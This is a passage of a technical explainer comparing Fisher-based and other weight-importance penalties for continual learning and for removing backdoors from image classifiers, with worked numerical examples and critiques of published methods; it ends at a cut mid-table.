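A small change to the weight lowers the loss on one example as much as it raises the loss on the other, so the average gradient is zero. A well-trained model has many such weights, because gradient descent stops moving a weight once the gradients from different examples cancel. At an exact minimum, the average gradient is zero for every weight, including those the task depends on most, so a score based on it would leave important weights unprotected. Taking the absolute value or the square of each gradient before averaging prevents the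 cancellation.

To see what the Hessian adds, take two examples with targets $y$ of −2 and 2, let the loss on each be $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$, and start with $w = 0$. The gradients are then +2 and −2. Moving the weight to 1 changes the losses from 2 each to 4.5 and 0.5, so the average rises by 0.5. The second derivative is 1, and $\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 1^2$ predicts that rise exactly. Replacing the second derivative with the average squared gradient, which is 4, would give a prediction of 2.

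The two measures also scale differently with the loss. Doubling the loss doubles the second derivative but quadruples the squared gradient, so they can agree at only one scale of the loss.

### True and empirical Fisher

A squared loss is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a model in which the targets are normally distributed around the prediction. The loss above corresponds to a variance of 1, but the two targets have a variance of 4. With a variance of 4 in the model, the loss would be $(w-y)^2/8$ and the gradients would be +0.5 and −0.5. The average squared gradient and the second derivative would both be 0.25. In this example, squared gradients measure curvature correctly only when the model's variance matches the variance of the targets.

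The true Fisher removes this dependence on the data's labels by averaging over the labels that the model itself predicts. The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the data. For one weight of a classifier they are

$$F_{\text{true}} = \frac1N\sum_n\sum_y p(y\mid x_n)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x_n)}{\partial w}\right)^2, \qquad F_{\text{emp}} = \frac1N\sum_n\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y_n\mid x_n)}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

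where $x_n$ is an input, $y_n$ its label in the data and $p$ the model's probability. In the original example with variance 1, the true Fisher is 1, the same as the second derivative. The empirical Fisher is 4. If the targets were −0.1 and 0.1, the empirical Fisher would fall to 0.01, while the true Fisher and the second derivative would stay at 1.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain when each version approximates curvature. For the usual classification and regression losses, the true Fisher equals the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs. The rest of the Hessian comes from the curvature of the network itself, multiplied by the prediction errors, so it shrinks, and the true Fisher approaches the Hessian, as the model fits its examples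 better. The empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher at a minimum if the model's probabilities match the process that generated the labels and there are enough data for the size of the model, so a good fit is not enough. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, which usually means they have too little data to meet the second condition.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the empirical Fisher matches the true Fisher either. Kunstner and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to three artificial datasets. The two Fishers agreed at the minimum of the loss when the classifier's assumptions held, although its accuracy was only 73 per cent. When the assumptions didn't hold, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong despite accuracy of at least 85 per cent. Their paper is mainly about optimisation, but they list elastic weight consolidation among the methods that others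 have reimplemented with the empirical Fisher.

Papers often don't distinguish the true Fisher, which uses labels drawn from the model, from the empirical Fisher, which uses labels from the data. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), for example, defines "the Fisher information matrix" with labels from the data. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, treat the diagonal Fisher as equal to the second derivative at the optimum, an equality that in general requires labels drawn from the model. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) gives the computation needed to sample from the model as the usual reason for choosing the empirical version. Kunstner and colleagues reject this reason, because drawing one label per example from the model's probabilities gives an unbiased estimate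 of the true Fisher for the same amount of computation.

### Why both shrink when the model is confident

Consider a classifier with two classes and one weight, where $w$ times an input feature $x$ is the score of the correct class relative to the other. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. The gradient has size $\varepsilon x$ if the label is correct and $(1-\varepsilon)x$ if it is wrong. On a correctly labelled example, the empirical Fisher is therefore $\varepsilon^2x^2$. The true Fisher averages over both labels,

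$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2x^2 + \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^2x^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)x^2$$

and this is also the exact second derivative. With $x = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the true Fisher is 0.0099 and the empirical Fisher is 0.0001. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, they are about 0.001 and 0.000001.

The true Fisher is small because the loss is almost flat near the anchor, but fine-tuning can move a weight out of the flat region. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the weight is about 4.6. Moving it to zero makes the model assign equal probability to the two classes and raises the loss by 0.68. A quadratic penalty based on the true Fisher estimates this increase as 0.10, and one based on the empirical Fisher estimates it as 0.001.

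The empirical and true Fisher can still agree on average. Suppose the model gives 99 per cent to one class for a group of 100 similar images, and one of the 100 belongs to the other class. The 99 ordinary images contribute 0.0001 each to the empirical Fisher and the exception contributes 0.98, so the average is 0.0099, the same as the true Fisher. Because the exception supplies 99 per cent of the total, the empirical Fisher falls close to zero if the model then memorises that image too.

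Suppose the owner of a backdoored model includes some green cars, correctly labelled "car", in the data for the empirical Fisher, while the model still classifies them as birds with 99 per cent confidence. Each has a squared error of 0.98, nearly 10,000 times that of a car the model classifies correctly with the same confidence. The scores will then be high for the very weights that the repair has to change. Labels drawn from the model avoid this extreme weighting.

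Confidence can also make the whole penalty negligible. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that when the Fisher was computed after convergence, the penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the loss on the data and had no effect. The remedy was to compute the Fisher at the tenth pass through the data, when the gradients were still large. A much larger penalty strength would also have made the penalty noticeable. A Fisher from the tenth pass describes the network at that point, which may differ from the network at the anchor.

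### Five ways to compute the same quantity

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports that most papers on elastic weight consolidation don't describe how they compute the Fisher, and compares five methods found in published work and code. In the harder of two tests, a network learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each. The table gives the final accuracy at each method's best penalty strength, with the standard error over 30 runs, and the total training time.

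| Fisher computation | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| True, all labels, all examples | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| True, all labels, 500 examples | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| True, one sampled label per example | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Empirical, squared after summing batches of 128 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

The differences between the versions are small next to the gain over no penalty. The true Fisher with all labels beats the empirical one by 1.6 points, about 1.6 standard errors of the difference if the runs were independent. These figures only weakly support Van de Ven's claim that the differences are significant. On the easier handwritten-digit test, all five versions reached about 99 per cent. Neither test included a uniform penalty, so they don't show how much of the 14-point gain came from the weighting.

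The batched version exists because the deep-learning library PyTorch normally returns one gradient for a whole batch of examples. Avalanche and PyCIL, popular libraries for continual learning, square this combined gradient. Van de Ven thinks the batched version is probably the most common one in the field. It has the same cancellation problem as the earlier example with gradients of +2 and −2, because a batch of those two examples gives zero.

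The cancellation is only partial over many random batches. If the gradients of individual examples are independent and average zero, the squared average of 128 of them is typically 1/128 of their average square. This factor is the same for every weight, so it changes only the overall strength of the penalty. Consistent with this, the batched version was as accurate as the ordinary empirical Fisher, but its best penalty strength on the digits was orders of magnitude larger than the true Fisher's. A penalty strength from one paper can therefore be useless with another paper's code.

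### Two corrections from 2026

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) proposes logit reversal as a remedy for vanishing importance. Logits are the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, and the method reverses their signs when computing the Fisher. With two classes, this swaps the probabilities. An example that the model labels correctly with 99 per cent confidence then contributes 0.98 instead of 0.0001, and one that it gets badly wrong contributes almost nothing. The method therefore protects most strongly what the model already does with confidence, and its result no longer estimates the curvature of the loss.

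In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, where the network learned 50 classes and then the rest in ten steps of five, the reported final accuracy was 5.8 per cent with ordinary elastic weight consolidation and 58.9 per cent with logit reversal. But a network that knew only the last five classes would score at most about 5 per cent, so the ordinary penalty had almost no effect. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, whose batched Fisher needs a much larger penalty strength, and their description of the training doesn't give the strengths they used. Much of the gain may come from making the penalty strong enough to have an effect.

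Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, compared logit reversal with ordinary elastic weight consolidation after tuning the strength of each. Logit reversal did worse on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of objects (56.9 against 59.8 per cent), but much better on an image-segmentation task and equally well on a language benchmark. The best strength on ImageNet-R was 3 for logit reversal and 333 for ordinary elastic weight consolidation.

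Wiest proposes a different correction: dividing each example's squared gradient by the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's outputs. In the two-class example, this turns $\varepsilon^2x^2$ into $x^2$, whatever the model's confidence. The score then measures how strongly a weight moves the output in the direction that affects the loss. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also means that examples the model fits almost perfectly still contribute almost nothing to the score.

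In a small classifier trained with 5 per cent of its labels flipped, the mislabelled examples accounted for 78 per cent of the total empirical Fisher. After the correction they accounted for 5 per cent, matching their share of the data. This could matter a good deal when the retain data contain labelling errors.

Wiest then ran a more controlled comparison on ImageNet-R, rescaling the importance scores to an average of one and choosing each penalty strength on separate validation data. The correction raised accuracy from 64.2 to 66.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1 points for the gain. The true Fisher with sampled labels reached 64.8 per cent. There was no clear difference on the language tasks. On ImageNet-R, the best strength for all three versions was the highest one tested, so a stronger penalty might have improved any of them. These experiments measured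 forgetting while networks learned new tasks, not while a behaviour was being removed.

### Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses

Synaptic Intelligence measures how much each weight contributed to the fall in the loss during the original training. It multiplies each of the weight's movements by the weight's gradient at that step and adds up the products. After training, it divides the total by the square of the weight's net movement, plus a small constant. If the loss is $\tfrac12kw^2$ and the weight moves a distance $D$ to the minimum, the loss falls by $\tfrac12kD^2$. Dividing by $D^2$ leaves $\tfrac12k$, which is half the curvature (the second derivative of the loss).

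*Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) showed that, in practice, Synaptic Intelligence's scores come mostly from gradient noise, because the method takes its gradient from the same small batch that determined the step. Suppose a weight has a gradient of +2 on one example and −2 on another, each batch contains one example, and the learning rate is 0.01. The weight moves by 0.02 in one direction and then by about 0.02 back. Synaptic Intelligence records two decreases in loss of about 0.04 each, although the average loss has hardly changed. The noise adds up to a sum of squared gradients.

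To test this, Benzing separated the score's bias from the rest of it. On a sequence of CIFAR tasks, the original method reached 74.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.5 per cent without the bias and 75.1 per cent using only the bias. He concludes that with Adam, a standard optimiser, the scores approximate the square root of the Fisher. Larger batches contain less noise, and with batches of 2,048 the original method's accuracy fell to 70.0 per cent, while a version that took its scores more directly from squared gradients still reached 74.4 per cent.

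Memory Aware Synapses needs no labels. It scores each weight by the absolute gradient of the squared length of the network's output vector, averaged over the examples. Benzing finds that these scores also approximate the square root of the Fisher. On the same CIFAR tasks they gave 73.7 per cent, against 73.1 for the Fisher and 73.5 for its square root.

Liu and Chang point out a weakness of Memory Aware Synapses when it is applied to logits. Suppose an input produces logits of 5, 0 and −10 for three classes. The gradient of the output's length is proportional to each logit, so in the last layer the class at −10 gets twice the importance of the predicted class. But its probability is about three in ten million, and moderate changes to its logit would make no practical difference. The penalty therefore restricts weights that the new task could have used. However, Benzing found that using logits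 or probabilities made no difference to performance, so the problem may depend on the task.

These methods rank very differently across experiments. Memory Aware Synapses beat elastic weight consolidation in all four settings of the associative-memory experiment by McAlister and colleagues, though only barely in one. In Wiest's controlled comparison on ImageNet-R, Memory Aware Synapses reached 46.0 per cent, 18 points below elastic weight consolidation. The method that ranks highest in a general comparison may therefore not be the best one for a different network.

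### What happens when a weight changes scale

The earlier example of rescaled units showed that a uniform penalty can change when the network's outputs do not. The importance scores differ in how well they correct for this. Suppose a program stores a weight $w$ as $w' = 10w$ and divides by 10 wherever it uses it. A movement of 0.3 in $w$ is then a movement of 3 in $w'$, and each gradient for $w'$ is a tenth of the gradient for $w$. For the weight with gradients of +2 and −2, the penalties change as follows.

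| Penalty term | In the old unit | In the new unit |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance alone | 0.09 | 9 |
| Average absolute gradient × squared distance | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Average squared gradient × squared distance | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Only the last row describes the effect on the network independently of the unit. Squaring the gradient produces a factor of 1/100, which cancels the factor of 100 from squaring the distance. A penalty that uses Memory Aware Synapses or the square root of the Fisher still depends on the scale, but less than a uniform penalty does.

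*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) states the general result that the full Fisher matrix gives the same local distance under any smooth change of coordinates. The matrix measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change, and those probabilities don't depend on the coordinates used for the weights. The diagonal keeps this property when each weight is rescaled separately, but not when the new coordinates mix weights. The empirical Fisher's diagonal also keeps it under separate rescaling, as the table shows, so this is a reason to prefer squared gradients to unweighted distances, but not to prefer the true Fisher to the empirical one.

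### Practical choices

The examples should come from the retained task, but people often use other data for convenience. Foster and colleagues compute the Fisher once on the whole training set, store it and discard the data. They argue that the forget data are usually too small a part of the set to change the values much. This is reasonable for most weights but not for those that serve only the targeted behaviour. If 1 per cent of the examples contain the trigger and a weight has a squared gradient of 1 on them and 0 elsewhere, its score is 0.01 instead of zero. If most other scores are around 0.0001, a penalty based on these scores would strongly protect a weight that should be free to change.

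An owner with no retain data can't directly measure how sensitive the retained task is to each weight. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) instead estimates the Fisher on the forget data and uses its inverse square root as the penalty strength. The penalty is therefore weakest on the weights that matter most to the forget data, but this method can't identify which of those weights the retained task also depends on. The penalty is also more sensitive to scale than a uniform one. Storing a weight as ten times its value multiplies this penalty by 1,000 and a uniform penalty by 100.

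The number of examples needed depends on how unevenly they contribute. In the group where one image in 100 supplied 99 per cent of the empirical Fisher, a random sample of 64 would miss such images about half the time, and when it did, the estimate would be a hundred times too small. Drawing one label per example from the model has the same problem, because the informative label rarely comes up. Averaging over all labels gives 0.0099 for every image, so a small sample would be enough. This may be why 500 examples with all labels did about as well as the full dataset in van de Ven's test. He recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula when computing time is short.

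That advice is hard to follow for language models, which have tens of thousands of possible tokens (words or parts of words) at each position. Averaging over all labels would need a separate gradient for each possible token. Wiest instead sampled one token per position for the true Fisher, and used only 64 examples per language task.

The scores describe the network at the anchor, and most methods never update them. They become less accurate as the weights move, partly because the importance of one weight can depend on how another has changed. Recomputing them during the repair would help, but it requires keeping the retain data and repeating the computation. Owners who expect several removal requests may prefer to reuse one set of scores, as Foster and colleagues do. In one of their tests, computing the training-set Fisher in advance cut their method's running time by about 84 per cent.

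Dividing all the scores by their overall average, as Wiest does, leaves their relative sizes unchanged and makes penalty strengths easier to compare, but not equivalent. If 1 per cent of the weights have a score of 100 and the rest have a score near zero, the average is 1, but most weights can change with almost no penalty. Each method therefore still needs its own search for a penalty strength.

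Normalising each layer separately changes the weighting. If each weight in the earlier example with $a = (100, 1)$ stands for a whole layer, dividing each layer's scores by their average turns both values into 1. This restores the uniform penalty and loses the entire 25.5-fold advantage. Layer normalisation may still make sense if the differences between layers are mostly estimation error, but it makes the penalty depend on the scale of each layer's weights again.

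The diagonal scores take as much memory as the weights, and the penalty also needs a copy of the anchor weights. At four bytes per number, each set takes about 39 megabytes for the green-car network, which has 9.7 million weights, and 12 gigabytes for a language model with three billion. The full Fisher matrix for the smaller network would have about 94 trillion entries, which is why nearly everyone uses the diagonal. In van de Ven's CIFAR-10 test, computing the true Fisher with all labels and examples added 345 seconds to a training time of 627 seconds, while the version with 500 examples added 41.

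One way to save memory with the largest models is to train fewer weights. Wiest fine-tuned a three-billion-weight language model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, so only the weights in those matrices needed scores. But LoRA also limits where the network can change, so a comparison with full fine-tuning would mix the effect of the penalty with the effect of choosing which weights to train.

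## Weighting each parameter by the ratio of two sensitivities

Most of the importance scores described so far measure how much the retained task depends on a weight. An owner who also has examples of the targeted behaviour can compute the same kind of score for that behaviour, and it seems natural to use both. A weight that matters a great deal for ordinary pictures of cars and hardly at all for the green-car backdoor should keep its value, while one that matters only for the backdoor should be free to change.

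Alam and colleagues, whose setting is a federated-learning participant removing its own backdoor, build this idea into an L1 penalty:

$$\lambda\sum_i \frac{b_i}{t_i}\,|d_i|$$

Here $d_i$ is the movement of weight $i$ from its anchor, $b_i$ is the size of the loss gradient on benign images with their correct labels, and $t_i$ is the size of the loss gradient on triggered images with the attacker's label. The method recomputes both gradients at every step of the removal. As written, the formula takes the absolute value only after combining the gradients from different images, so gradients with opposite signs can cancel.

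The following four weights cover the possible combinations. A high gradient is 1 and a low one is 0.01.

| The weight matters to | Benign gradient | Backdoor gradient | Strength from the ratio | Strength from the benign gradient alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task only | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Backdoor only | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

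Under an L1 penalty, if we ignore the retain term, a weight leaves its anchor only if its backdoor gradient exceeds the penalty's strength. A uniform penalty with $\lambda = 3$ holds all four weights, because no backdoor gradient is greater than 1, and the backdoor survives. Weighting by the ratio lowers the threshold for the backdoor-only weight to 0.03, so only that weight moves. Reducing the uniform penalty to 0.5 would free the backdoor-only weight, but also the shared one. No uniform strength moves the backdoor-only weight alone, so weighting has an advantage here.

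But the benign gradient alone has the same effect at $\lambda = 3$. Dividing by the backdoor gradient changes the penalty strength for only two of the weights. It makes the penalty on the ordinary-task weight a hundred times stronger, although the pull on that weight was too small to move it anyway. It also gives the unused weight the same penalty strength as the shared one, although moving the shared one does far more harm.

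### The earlier defence already had weights

The method of Alam and colleagues builds on BAERASER. *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) proposed BAERASER as a defence for a model's owner. The owner doesn't know the trigger, so BAERASER first trains a generative model to find patterns that push many different images into the same class. It then removes the response to these patterns by gradient ascent, with a retain term on clean images and an L1 penalty on distance from the anchor weights. Alam and colleagues describe the unweighted version of their own method as analogous to BAERASER, but BAERASER's published formula is already weighted. It multiplies each weight's movement by the size of its gradient on clean data, which is the numerator of the ratio. Alam and colleagues added the denominator.

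BAERASER also recomputes its gradients at every step. In the quadratic model from the derivation above, the loss on clean data is $\tfrac12\sum_i a_i d_i^2$, where $a_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to moving weight $i$. The gradient for that weight has size $a_i|d_i|$, which BAERASER uses as the strength of its L1 penalty. If the program treats this strength as a constant within each step, the penalty pulls the weight back with a force of $\beta a_i|d_i|$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's overall strength. The best quadratic penalty and the retain term exert exactly the same pull, so in this model BAERASER's penalty has the same effect as giving the clean images more weight in the loss. The two can differ in a real network, where the retain term may push one weight away from its anchor to compensate for a change in another, while the penalty always pulls it back.

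Liu and colleagues tested BAERASER against three attacks, with three trigger sizes each, giving the defence 5 per cent of the clean data. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the average attack success rate from 99.3 to 8.2 per cent, and benign accuracy fell from 83.9 to 74.7 per cent. (Their summary figure of less than 5 per cent accuracy lost holds as an average over four datasets, two of which are easy.) The strongest rival, which distils knowledge from a cleaned copy of the model, left an attack success rate of 29.2 per cent and a benign accuracy of 69.5 per cent. BAERASER was better on both measures, so trading one for the other cannot explain its lead. The ascent on recovered triggers might explain it even without the penalty weights.

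They also varied the penalty strength relative to the other two terms. For the attack called TrojanNN on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows.

| Relative strength | Attack success rate (%) | Benign accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.4 | 62.8 |
| 0.01 | 7.8 | 66.1 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 68.5 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 71.3 |
| 10 | 27.7 | 73.0 |
| 100 | 30.4 | 75.6 |

As expected, a stronger penalty preserves more accuracy and more of the backdoor. Up to a strength of 1, accuracy rises by 8.4 points and the attack success rate by only 5.1. The next increase in strength adds 1.8 points of accuracy and nearly triples the attack success rate. Liu and colleagues did not test a uniform penalty, which would have shown how much the weights contribute.

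### The ablation

Alam and colleagues compared their weighted penalty with a uniform one, both at a strength of 3. They report that weighting reduced the final backdoor accuracy by 17.99 per cent for the green cars and by 15.32 per cent for a backdoor on rare images, such as Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. For backdoors that make the model mistake one class for another, the reductions were 12.64 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 4.03 per cent on CIFAR-100. Each figure averages over three schedules of how often the participant took part, with ten runs per schedule. It isn't clear whether the figures are percentage points or relative reductions.

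The removal reached the joint model over rounds in which the other participants kept training as usual. Their training weakens a backdoor by itself, so the final figures combine this decay with the effect of the removal. The ablation also does not compare benign accuracy with and without the weights, so the weighted version may have removed more of the backdoor but also harmed the retained task more.

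Even if benign accuracy was the same, the result has at least three possible explanations. The ratio may be a good weighting. The benign gradient alone may explain the result, as it does in the example with four weights. Or a uniform penalty of strength 3 may be too strong for gradients of this size, in which case a weaker uniform penalty would have removed the difference. To tell these apart, Alam and colleagues would have needed to tune the uniform penalty separately and add a version weighted by the benign gradient alone.

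Their experiment with penalty strengths of 2, 3 and 4 makes the ablation even harder to interpret. As the strength rose, the backdoor accuracy fell and the model's weights ended up further from the other participants' weights. A penalty on movement should do the reverse, as it did in BAERASER. Alam and colleagues say that a stronger penalty restrains excessive unlearning but also has a considerable effect on the loss. This does not explain why pulling the weights back leaves them further away. Part of the reason may be that they measured distance from the other participants' models, which were also moving, rather than from the anchor weights.

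Very large ratios could also produce this pattern. An L1 penalty pulls with the same force at any distance from the anchor, so each step of gradient descent moves a weight by the learning rate times $\lambda$ times the ratio. At the paper's initial learning rate of 0.00001 and $\lambda = 3$, a ratio of 10,000 gives a step of 0.3. A weight 0.001 from its anchor would land 0.299 past it and then jump back. These jumps grow with $\lambda$, so a stronger penalty would scatter the weights more widely. Large random changes would also disrupt the backdoor, and probably some of the retained task. This is only an inference, since the paper does not report how large the ratios were.

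### Counting the backdoor gradient twice

The ratio can be tested in the quadratic model with exact sensitivities and no overshoot. The removal term already pulls on each weight in proportion to $g_i$, the rate at which moving that weight weakens the backdoor. With penalty strengths $a_i$, the solution moves each weight in proportion to $g_i/a_i$, which is the best possible trade between removing the backdoor and keeping the other behaviours. Dividing the strengths by $|g_i|$ makes the movement proportional to $g_i|g_i|/a_i$. The backdoor's sensitivity then counts twice, once in the pull and once in the penalty, so fine-tuning moves the weights with the largest $|g_i|$ too much relative to the others.

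In an example with two weights, moving either one by the same amount incurs the same penalty, $a = (1, 1)$, but the first contributes twice as much to the removal, $g = (2, 1)$. The required removal is $c = 1$.

| Penalty strength | Movements | Damage to the retained task |
|---|---|---|
| $a_i$ | 0.400 and 0.200 | 0.100 |
| $a_i/\lvert g_i\rvert$ | 0.444 and 0.111 | 0.105 |
| $a_i/g_i^2$ | 0.471 and 0.059 | 0.112 |

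All three rows achieve the same removal. Moving either weight by the same amount does equal harm to the behaviour being kept, so the strengths in the top row form a uniform penalty, and the ratio does slightly worse here than no weighting. The middle row corresponds to Alam and colleagues' rule, because their benign gradient has size $a_i|d_i|$ in this model and the penalty therefore exerts a force of $\lambda a_i|d_i|/|g_i|$.

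In general, dividing by $|g_i|^p$ multiplies the smallest possible damage by

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |g_i|^{2+2p}/a_i\right)\left(\sum_i g_i^2/a_i\right)}{\left(\sum_i |g_i|^{2+p}/a_i\right)^2}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again shows that this factor is at least 1. It equals 1 only when $|g_i|$ is the same for every weight that contributes, and the division then changes only the overall strength.

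The extra damage is larger when a model has one influential weight and many minor ones. Suppose one weight has $g = 10$, a hundred others have $g = 1$, and moving any of them by the same amount does equal damage. The best solution gets half of the removal from the influential weight, with a damage of 0.0025. Dividing each weight's penalty by $|g_i|$ raises that share to 91 per cent and the damage to 0.0042. Dividing by $g_i^2$ raises them to 99 per cent and 0.0049.

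Weighting by the ratio also has no benefit over a uniform penalty when the two sensitivities rise and fall together. With $g = (10, 1)$ and $a = (100, 1)$, every $a_i/g_i^2$ equals 1, so the penalty is uniform again. The damage is 0.49, compared with 0.25 with penalty strengths $a_i$.

Dividing by the backdoor gradient also makes the penalty depend on the scale of each weight again. Storing a weight as ten times its value leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty grows tenfold, as a uniform L1 penalty would, while BAERASER's penalty stays the same.

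The model assumes that the owner knows every $g_i$ exactly. With a few dozen triggered images, many small gradients will be mostly noise, and moving the corresponding weights harms the retained task without helping the removal. The ratio penalises changes to these weights more heavily. This might outweigh the few per cent lost to double counting in the two-weight example, but neither Alam and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested it.

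### Denominators close to zero

Weights that hardly affect the backdoor have a backdoor gradient close to zero, so their ratio can be enormous. In networks whose units output zero for negative inputs, the gradient can also be exactly zero, because a unit that outputs zero on every triggered image passes no gradient to the weights feeding it. The ratio is then infinite, or undefined if the benign gradient is also zero. An infinite strength multiplied by a movement of zero is undefined in computer arithmetic, so training could fail at the first step. Alam and colleagues mention no safeguard against this.

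The usual safeguard is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, which caps the strength at $b_i/\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is much larger than the backdoor gradients, every denominator is nearly the same, so the penalty is nearly proportional to the benign sensitivity alone. In the example with $g = (2, 1)$, using $a_i/(|g_i|+\varepsilon)$ lowers the damage from 0.105 at $\varepsilon = 0$ to 0.102 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.100 at $\varepsilon = 10$. A large $\varepsilon$ therefore removes the double counting as well as the numerical problem. If a paper reports good results with a ratio but doesn't give its $\varepsilon$, readers can't tell whether the denominator had any effect.

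Clipping sets a minimum and a maximum for the ratio. With limits of 0.1 and 10, the strengths in the table of four weights become 10, 1, 1 and 0.1. If the limits are close together, most weights are set to one limit or the other, and the penalty is nearly uniform within each of these two groups. Clipping makes overshoot less likely but does not rule it out, because overshoot also depends on the learning rate. A safer update moves each weight towards its anchor by the smaller of the penalty's step and the remaining distance, so it cannot overshoot.

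Recomputing the ratio during removal creates another difficulty, because the penalty can weaken as the backdoor disappears. The gradient for the label "bird" on a green car is small while the model is confident in that label. In the two-class example, it grows from $0.01x$ to $0.99x$ as the probability of "bird" falls from 0.99 to 0.01. If the benign gradient stays the same, the ratio falls by a factor of 99, so the penalty is weakest once the backdoor has gone, when further gradient ascent only does harm. A rise in the benign gradient may compensate, but only after performance on the retained task has begun to fall.

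### From penalties to masks

Raising each ratio to higher and higher powers sends the strengths above 1 to infinity and those below 1 to zero. In the limit, the penalty becomes a hard mask that freezes some weights and leaves the others free. SalUn, an unlearning method from 2023, uses this kind of mask. It fine-tunes only the weights for which the loss on the forget data has a large gradient, so its mask depends on the backdoor's sensitivity but not the retained task's. In the table of four weights, it would free both the shared weight and the backdoor-only weight, and would rely on the rest of the training objective to limit harm to the retained task.

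For masks, a ratio is the right tool. If only the weights in a set $S$ may move, the smallest possible damage in the quadratic model is

$$R_S = \frac{c^2}{2}\,\frac{1}{\sum_{i\in S} g_i^2/a_i}$$

An owner who wants to edit a fixed number of weights should therefore choose those with the largest $g_i^2/a_i$. Within that set, the best penalty still uses $a_i$ alone. In the example with one influential weight and a hundred minor ones, editing only the influential one doubles the damage, from 0.0025 to 0.005, but leaves 99 per cent of the weights untouched. This could be worthwhile if the owner needs to store or inspect the edit, or doubts the estimates of $a_i$ for weights that contribute little.

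A masked method may beat a uniform penalty over the whole network simply because it edits fewer weights, so a random mask of the same size would be a useful control.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening, the method that Foster and colleagues propose, uses a ratio without any fine-tuning. It computes one diagonal Fisher value per weight on the forget data, $F_{f,i}$, and one on the whole training set, $F_{D,i}$. It then selects the weights for which

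$$F_{f,i} > \alpha F_{D,i}$$

and multiplies each selected weight by

$$\beta_i = \min\left(\frac{\lambda F_{D,i}}{F_{f,i}},\, 1\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the threshold and $\lambda$ controls the shrinkage. Suppose $\alpha = 10$, $\lambda = 1$, and a weight of 0.5 has a Fisher value of 0.05 on the forget data and 0.001 on all the data. The ratio is 50, which exceeds the threshold, so $\beta_i$ is 0.02 and the weight shrinks to 0.01. A weight with a ratio of 5 keeps its value.

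This method avoids double counting because it has no removal gradient. The forget data enter only through the ratio, which has to determine both where to change the model and by how much. To justify using the ratio, suppose the model fits both sets of data well, so that neither loss has much slope, and the Fisher values match the curvature. Setting a weight $w_i$ to zero then raises the loss on the forget data by about $\tfrac12F_{f,i}w_i^2$ and the loss on all the data by about $\tfrac12F_{D,i}w_i^2$. To raise the forget loss by a given amount while raising the overall loss as little as possible, one should start with the weights that have the highest ratios $F_{f,i}/F_{D,i}$. This reasoning treats the effects of different weights as independent, which is more doubtful here than in fine-tuning because the changes are large.

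Foster and colleagues shrink selected weights by varying amounts because setting them all to zero would treat a weight just above the threshold like one far above it. With their settings, though, these amounts differ little. A selected weight has a ratio above $\alpha$, so its $\beta_i$ is below $\lambda/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, every selected weight loses more than 90 per cent of its size, while a weight just below the threshold loses nothing. For face recognition, they use $\alpha = 50$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, which leaves less than 0.2 per cent of each selected weight and is in practice very close to setting them all to zero.

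Using the whole training set instead of the retain data also limits the ratio. If the forget data make up a share $q$ of the training set, $F_{D,i}$ is at least $qF_{f,i}$, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/q$. The limit is 100 for one class out of 100 but only 10 for one class out of ten, where a threshold of 10 would select no weights. At $q = 0.05$, a threshold of 10 on the whole training set is equivalent to a threshold of 19 on the retain data alone. A threshold that works for a small removal request can therefore select no weights for a larger one.

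Most of the tests compare dampening with methods that involve some retraining. A smaller set includes Fisher forgetting, proposed by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto in 2020, which was too slow to run in every test. As Foster and colleagues describe it, Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, with more noise for weights that matter more to the forget data relative to the retain data. It changes the whole network, whereas dampening changed 1.7 per cent of the weights when removing the rocket class from a network trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives a ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on the retain data, then on the forget data. CIFAR-20 groups the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into twenty.

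| Data to forget | Original model | Retrained without the data | Fisher forgetting | Selective Synaptic Dampening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
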